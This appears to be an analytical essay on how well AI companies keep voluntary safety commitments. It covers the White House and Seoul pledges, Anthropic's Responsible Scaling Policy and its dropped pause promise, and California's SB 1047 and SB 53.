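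The administration obtained the commitments quickly, an advantage that a score does not measure. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that several people considered them a good first step, faster and more flexible than legislation, and said they gave policymakers a chance to see possible rules in action. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. If so, the lawmakers who were supposed to take the next step are partly responsible for the disappointment.

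### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a more specific promise. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, committed each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

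The signatories also affirmed all eight practices from the White House text. Nine of them had already signed that text, so they were renewing their promises, this time without a clause about how long the promises would last.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the South Korean company Naver had frameworks well before the deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs just before it, in February 2025. So many companies publishing at once is better evidence of influence than anything in the White House scores, because the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The deadline made companies do work they would otherwise have put off.

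However, publishing a document did not by itself fulfill the whole promise. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave no company a grade above B-. Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft. That May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that the company had then missed its own deadline for the final version.

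Four more companies had joined by then, making 20 signatories. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, showed that 12 had published frameworks, including xAI. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

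Some of the published frameworks also lacked the central promise to halt deployment or development under certain conditions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Even when a framework includes this promise, it can be hard to tell whether the company has kept it, because of the vague wording that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised.

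Two of the late companies had still not published a framework by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish one. Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open models, which let customers build in the safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral did not keep the promise it signed to publish a framework.

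The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approach danger thresholds. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views could affect the grades, but they matter much less to the finding of whether a company has published a framework, because anyone can check that.

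### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google met the Seoul deadline, but on 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card, which usually describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google said that it had tested the model and that the release was experimental. It published a short model card in mid-April and a longer report later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them.

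The wording on timing favours Google. In the White House text, companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope" but set no date for them. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks before deployment and to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but it also sets no deadline for each model. A company could therefore test a model in March, publish the results in April and argue that it had done everything it promised.

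Google's description of the release as experimental is a weaker defence. Neither text makes an exception for experimental releases, and within days Google had opened the model to people with free accounts. For those three weeks, the public was using the model while outsiders had no report to help them check Google's assurance that it was safe. Google probably did what the wording of its promises required, but the delay defeated much of the purpose of a safety report. A requirement to publish on the day of release would have settled whether Google had complied.

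### A precedent from the chemical industry

Other industries have relied on voluntary promises for longer. American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The industry's trade association required members to adopt ten principles and six codes of practice. Under the codes, companies had to reduce waste, for example, but could choose their own targets. One of the association's board members called the programme's enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, nobody outside had to verify it, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

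King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used emissions reports that American law required from factories, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, then estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

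By this measure, a company improved if its relative emissions fell from one year to the next. This kept large companies from looking bad just because they were large.

Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other companies. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical tests, but King and Lenox advise caution about that result, which was not statistically significant in a stricter test that relied on companies joining or leaving the programme. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members, possibly because membership made them look responsible to people who could not easily check their conduct.

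Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The comparison with non-members shows why it would be a mistake to credit Responsible Care with this drop, as a trade association that looked only at its members could have done. But the programme may also have drawn public attention to the companies outside it and pushed them to improve, and the gap between members and non-members would not include that benefit.

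Responsible Care is only one programme, so it gives a very rough idea of how often voluntary promises work. But King and Lenox blame its weakness on a lack of penalties and independent checks, and the White House commitments lacked both. They contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety body, which was more successful and had the backing of a government regulator.

The chemical industry responded by replacing its old codes and introducing a security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry representative in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. But to show that Responsible Care was not working, the researchers needed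 emissions data that the law already required factories to report. Nobody has comparable figures for AI companies, so a similar study of the White House commitments is not yet possible.

### How a promise lapses

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, it announced the change, so critics knew what to object to. A company that signed the White House commitments can stop keeping one without saying so, and it may not even have to admit to itself that it has broken a promise.

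The clause on duration gives companies one way to argue that some of the commitments have ended. California now requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the European Union has its own rules. A company could argue that these laws have replaced its promise to test models for dangerous capabilities, but it would have more trouble making that argument about its promise to support cancer research. The clause does not specify whether the eight commitments end together or one at a time, or whether a state or foreign law counts. If Biden's executive order did replace some of the promises in 2023, it is also unclear whether they came back into effect when Trump revoked the order. The companies and the White House never agreed on who would decide these questions.

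The scope of the commitments also gives companies a way to avoid them. Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover every leading model today, but if the frontier moves, a company doesn't have to report on a new model that is slightly weaker than a rival's best. Wang and colleagues note that the version for the September signatories instead compared new models with the company's own most advanced one. Two companies with equally powerful models could therefore have different obligations.

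The Biden administration, which received the commitments, is also out of office. It said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but it set up no system to monitor them, and the text of the commitments is now in an archive of Biden's White House website. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments on what they did about each one. If the White House had required a report every year, a company that abandoned a commitment would have had to disclose that or publicly miss a deadline.

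## Anthropic's pause commitment, dropped in 2026

In the White House commitments, no company promised to hold back a model it could not make safe. Two months later, Anthropic went further in its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training and release if a model was about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, before its models reached the capability levels at which it expected the safeguards to be hardest to provide, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. But the promise lasted nearly two and a half years, long enough to affect how the company worked.

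### From threshold to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The two write for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, but give their own views. The policy consisted of if-then commitments and worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic named capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.
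2. It tested its models for these capabilities every three months, or sooner if their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more chips. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase short of the threshold.
3. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. ASL-3, for instance, covered blocking requests for help with weapons and protecting model weights from thieves.
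4. If those safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were.

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what models at those levels would be like. So its promise for the most dangerous models was to install safeguards it had not yet specified, or else stop.

The company soon found even the detailed parts hard to follow exactly. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses from the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the fixed tests with a broader requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

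Anthropic also relaxed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal model weights, from the threats it had to withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by bypassing a model's safeguards than by theft. This may be right, but Anthropic reached that conclusion in the same month it first activated ASL-3, just as the stricter standard would have started to apply.

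### An escape clause that grew

The promise to pause always had an exception, though few real situations would have met its terms as first written. Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it.

Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version, published in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of the thresholds without "equivalent" measures. Several companies were at the frontier, and a competitor with weaker safeguards would have been enough, even if it was not malicious and no catastrophe was near. If it did so, Anthropic said it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

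This clause was in a footnote. In the opening summary of version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the promise much firmer than it was.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy for version 3.0. Its central argument in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

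Anthropic therefore split its old requirements into plans it would follow whatever its competitors did and recommendations for the whole industry that it would not promise to follow alone.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Help for novices making chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
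| Security against theft by states | Expected for more capable models | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A higher threshold, and no promise to make such a case |
| Public goals | General standards for future models | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific, non-binding goals |
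| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, also covering some unreleased models |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It also kept a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. A new clause commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if the safeguard is clearly better and costs about the same.

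Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic wrote the new version to prepare for.

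None of the four later versions restores the general promise. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not commit to doing so. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

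Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, narrows access to the complete Risk Reports. Anthropic previously had to share them with all staff who have regular clearance. It must now share them with at least 200 employees, and staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions.

Version 3.4 also changes the threshold for automated AI research, for the second time since February. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model now crosses it if the model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be the reason that overall progress has doubled in speed, with two years' progress made in one. If compute and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times, so doubled progress would mean growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times. The second test is not met if AI does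 much of the research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Anthropic's own assessment

In a post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reviewed what it had hoped the policy would achieve. It had wanted a rule that would make the company do safety work it might otherwise put off. It had also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, that the thresholds would create agreement about when AI had become dangerous, and that governments would be helping to put the hardest safeguards in place by the time they were due.

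The policy was most effective at forcing progress against chemical and biological misuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, believes the company would not have become so good at resisting jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) without a policy very like this one.

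His account of the work makes this plausible. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners selling Claude on other platforms ran the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities, and did not all agree on what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common target and put one officer in charge of it. But Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort, and he thinks the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security work.

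OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the policy within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require companies to have similar frameworks. It is hard to tell whether this would have happened without Anthropic's policy, because METR was promoting the same idea to the whole industry in 2023, and Karnofsky had helped it do so before he joined Anthropic.

The thresholds did not create agreement about danger. Anthropic found that sometimes nobody could tell whether a model near a threshold had crossed it. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

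Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by applying the safeguards anyway, as it did in May 2025. This was cautious, but it gave governments little reason to act, because the company could not tell them that its models were definitely dangerous. Anthropic says that politicians had in any case turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that federal discussions of safety had made little progress.

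Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to provide the higher safeguards alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund note that in version 3.0 Anthropic moved the level below that, RAND's Security Level 4, to the industry recommendations. The quotation is therefore better evidence that the higher safeguards are difficult to provide than a reason for dropping Security Level 4.

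### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

One of Karnofsky's criticisms of the old policy is that Anthropic had an incentive not to find its models dangerous, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a pause of months or years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

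This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose, in an invented example, that a company loses F if it declares a threshold crossed when it was not, and M if it fails to declare a real crossing. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed. Counting only these two mistakes, the company does better to declare if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If M is 4 and F is 1, the company should declare once p passes 20 percent. If declaring means stopping work for a year, and F therefore rises to 10, it will wait until p passes 10 / 14, or 71 percent. When p is between 20 and 71 percent, the same evidence would lead the company to declare if F were 1 but not if F were 10. Anthropic's evidence about biological risk was neither clearly reassuring nor clearly alarming, so the consequences of declaring could easily have determined whether it declared.

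Anthropic's conduct is consistent with this. It applied ASL-3 without being sure it had to, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The higher levels would have cost far more, and the company's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years.

A less charitable reading of the timing is that Anthropic dropped the threshold because its models were getting close to it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. The assessment relied on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. This spared it little work in the short term, because crossing the threshold would have required a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned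 models, and it had just published a related report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. The rewrite made a bigger difference at the more distant thresholds, which could have required a pause.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure deserves some weight because it is unflattering to his employer. But he was also arguing for a change that the pressure would justify, and outsiders cannot check his assurance that the pressure never distorted a decision.

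Version 3.0 reduces the incentive to understate danger by letting Anthropic report a high risk without having to stop. The alternative is to keep the requirement to stop and let someone outside the company judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for the industry, where it recommends that third parties decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough. Its own Risk Reports require outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so it still has some of the old incentive to understate danger.

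### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky concluded from this experience that a forcing function works when its target is ambitious but achievable. Resisting jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects was hard but proved possible. Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required stopping even the company's own technical experts from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic probably met without some of the extra measures. The goals for ASL-4 were so remote that teams could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements did not apply soon.

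The explanation is sensible, but it rests on one participant's judgment of a few targets at one company. Blocking weapons requests was also a clearer task than resisting a foreign intelligence service, so clarity may have mattered as much as difficulty. Missing the old targets could also have led to a pause, but Karnofsky thinks they motivated people mostly because everyone knew the leadership had publicly endorsed them. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep motivating people. If he is right, the Roadmap should work nearly as well without the threat of a pause.

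Early results are mildly encouraging. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and completed an internal report on data retention. These steps show that the work had started, but not that security had improved. A more demanding goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was for its own methods to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined by January 2027. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed, but it met the goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early.

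That could mean the Roadmap pushed people to work harder, or the goal was easier than it looked. Anthropic also set the goal and judged the result itself. A goal that conflicted with a product launch would be a much better test, because the main difference between the old policy and the new one is that Anthropic no longer promises to delay such a launch.

The company has also kept up the new reporting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on an unreleased model and on how its argument could be wrong. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but that review is no substitute for an independent one.

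### How binding was the promise?

Many critics were less troubled by the new policy than by how Anthropic had described the old one. One wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses, whose crew tied him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Others said that people had relied on the promise, even when choosing their careers.

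Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment. He says he always saw the policy as a first attempt that would change a great deal, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Critics also quoted an Anthropic researcher's earlier defence of the policy, and the researcher replied that he had only been answering a complaint that the conditions for a pause were unclear. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025, was not there when it made the commitments. His account is therefore better evidence of what the idea's designers intended than of what Anthropic's staff told people in 2023 and 2024.

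Anthropic's own documents largely support the critics. In version 3.0, the company writes that its previous policy had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is hard to reconcile with the defence that the promise had always depended on competitors. The old policy did contain the escape clause, but Anthropic omitted it from this summary.

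Another objection is that a promise doesn't bind its maker if the maker can rewrite it at will. On this view, a pause always depended on a condition the policy never stated, which was that Anthropic's leaders would still think pausing was a good idea when the time came. Karnofsky replies that "at will" is wrong, because the rewrite took a year of hard work. The company's directors must also approve changes after consulting the trust. These obstacles are real, but they are all inside the company, and people who had relied on the promise had no say. They also got no warning, because version 3.0 took effect the day it was published. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version any earlier than that. A notice period of a few months would have left the company free to change its mind while giving employees, customers and legislators time to respond.

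Critics also asked why so few people were discussing money. A long pause would probably have made Anthropic less valuable, and the people defending the change had a financial stake in it. Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder, and Karnofsky is married to Dario's sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Anthropic was still private at the time of the criticism and went public in November 2026.

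Anyone can assess the argument about competition without trusting Karnofsky, so his conflict of interest does not refute it. The conflict matters more for claims that only insiders can check, such as how close Anthropic was to meeting a higher security standard or how much a pause would have cost. For those claims, an assessment by people with no stake in the company would be much stronger evidence than Karnofsky's word, even if he is sincere.

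### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, explained itself and added other measures, as it did. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

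Their preference depends on how likely Anthropic was to pause. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely, and if they are right, dropping the promise gave up little except a false sense of security. But if the chance was even one in five, the world lost some real protection, as well as a chance for a leading company to show by pausing that it took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund acknowledge that Anthropic admitting to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report would not have the same effect. Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have helped in the political climate of early 2026. He expected people to see Anthropic as alarmist and competitors to take advantage.

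The argument against using the escape clause is less convincing. Williams and Freund say the clause would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little to existing risks, even if they added a lot. But version 3.0 allows the same claim. If AI across the industry poses a high risk, Anthropic may still go ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small. It must then compare itself with competitors, describe its efforts to get regulation, and obtain the approval of its directors and the trust if the claim plays a major role. Those conditions are useful, but Anthropic could have attached them to the escape clause.

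Karnofsky worried that waiting to change the policy would leave staff with two incompatible plans, since the Roadmap called for what was achievable and the old policy required whatever would make the risk low. He also thought that a last-minute change would look much worse than an early one and encourage other companies to abandon their own promises. Announcing the change early was at least more honest than planning to use the clause while letting people believe the company would pause.

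The three options leave out intermediate ones. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause for the safeguards it knew how to build and dropped it for the rest. It could also have promised a delay of fixed length. Williams and Freund themselves suggest undemanding commitments that Anthropic could have made unconditionally, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the directors approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Dropping the unlimited promise openly was probably better than keeping it with no intention of following it, but Anthropic did not have to replace it with so few firm commitments.

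### Which problems competition explains

Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for the change. But a company with no rivals would still have struggled to tell whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and its laboratory trials would still have finished too late. It would also have had to define ASL-4 eventually. These problems come from the design of if-then commitments, so a law that imposed the same thresholds on everyone would have them too.

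The record of ASL-3 suggests that the design works under conditions like those Anthropic had then. It knew roughly what to build, could afford to build it, and was willing to act before it was sure that the model had crossed the threshold. Acting that early meant requiring the safeguard unless the model was shown to be safe, instead of waiting for proof of danger. That rule is practical if the safeguard is a filter on a few subjects, but if it is a pause of several years, a company might have to stop over a danger that does not exist.

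A company that pauses alone loses customers and influence, and the benefit is uncertain because its competitors continue to develop similar models. A rule for all companies would prevent much of that loss. But Anthropic withdrew its promise before competition had forced it to choose whether to pause. The case therefore shows what the company expected to happen, but not whether a competitor would have exploited a pause or how much safety research would have suffered.

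Later events suggest that short delays are more feasible than the argument for version 3.0 implied. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

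*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay. But share prices reflect many things, and the six-week delay was much shorter than the years-long pause Karnofsky feared. OpenAI had also paused some of its training that autumn, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to wait. Still, Anthropic delayed on its own initiative nine months after arguing that it could not promise to do so.

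Amodei sees no contradiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and he wants legislation that would slow all the leading companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz agrees with parts of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's own precautions badly inadequate. He finds the company's record mixed, with some costly decisions in favour of safety and others against it.

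One of Amodei's new measures is a small if-then commitment. If Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make future models more capable. The company knows in advance how long the delay will be, and an outsider with access to its records could check whether it waited. People may argue over what "advances the frontier" means, as they did over the old thresholds, but because the delay is only two weeks, Anthropic has less reason to avoid admitting that a model qualifies. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and hopes to make such steps formal over time. Version 3.4 of the policy, which was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December, contains no such rule.

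## Two proposed laws: California's vetoed bill and the EU's withdrawn directive

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because one careful company cannot slow its competitors. A law can bind all of them, and lawmakers in California and the European Union each tried to enact one. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Neither took effect, so nobody knows how well their rules would have worked. A good part of the California bill was later enacted in a weaker law, SB 53. People harmed by AI in Europe have to rely on a separate law that covers only some of the cases the directive would have covered.

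### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's bill in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its developer used more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train it and the computing power cost more than $100 million. The bill would also have put duties on the owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, the smallest such cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. A company that adapted someone else's model would have been responsible for the result if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

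The bill was aimed at "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes committed by an AI model. Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it from theft and misuse;
- be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy under its control;
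- write and follow a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check.

The bill would then have required the developer to test the model before releasing it or using it internally for ordinary work, and would have barred that release or use if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

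The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for later ones. The attorney general could also have asked for damages and court orders. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how the developer's protocol compared with those of similar companies, so following a weak protocol might not have been enough.

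### How the bill changed and who opposed it

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists six amended versions of the California bill between May and late August 2024. The original bill's standard was a "positive safety determination", which Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes as a reasonable belief that a model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The final bill's standard was reasonable care. Legislators also replaced a planned regulator with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose main task was to approve yearly updates to the compute thresholds. In August they removed criminal penalties for false statements and made it harder to fine a company before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes, and later wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks,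 though it was not certain.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. In the Assembly that is 54 of 80 members, six more than voted for the bill.

The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener argued that governments had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and then "wringing our hands". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI said that rules on such risks should come from the federal government. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against it, which is unusual for a state bill, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s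 first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

Companies that publish their model weights had a more specific complaint, because anyone can download and alter such a model. The final bill limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, but still required the developer to take reasonable care that other people's modest changes did not make the model catastrophically dangerous. Meta could not have guaranteed that for a model it had released, and might have decided not to publish its largest models.

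### Newsom's veto message

In his message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in solving it. He objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate and to the evidence behind the bill.

Newsom mainly argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law limited to expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". The bill partly addressed this by having a state agency update the compute threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not lower the $100 million cost threshold, so cheaper models would have stayed exempt however dangerous they became. The gap was real, but the veto left the expensive models unregulated as well. Senator Scott Wiener complained that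 Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can cover too few models and be too strict with those it covers. But the law Newsom signed a year later has the same compute threshold, which makes it hard to believe that his objection about model size decided the veto.

He also faulted the bill for ignoring where people used a model and for applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". That criticism makes sense for a law about hiring or medical decisions, where the same software can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. It is weaker against a law about weapons, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

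Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. The bill already required developers to consider that guidance, and it would have produced evidence because they had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Still, this is the most credible of his reasons because he acted on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he enlisted outside experts to advise the state. Their work shaped the next law.

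Wiener replied more broadly that companies' voluntary commitments are unenforceable and that the veto left developers of powerful AI with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The poor record of the White House commitments supports his point about enforcement. Teri Olle, whose group co-sponsored the bill, said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" for responsible limits on AI.

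### What came back in SB 53

In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the recommendations of the working group Newsom had set up after the veto. The Senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

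| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
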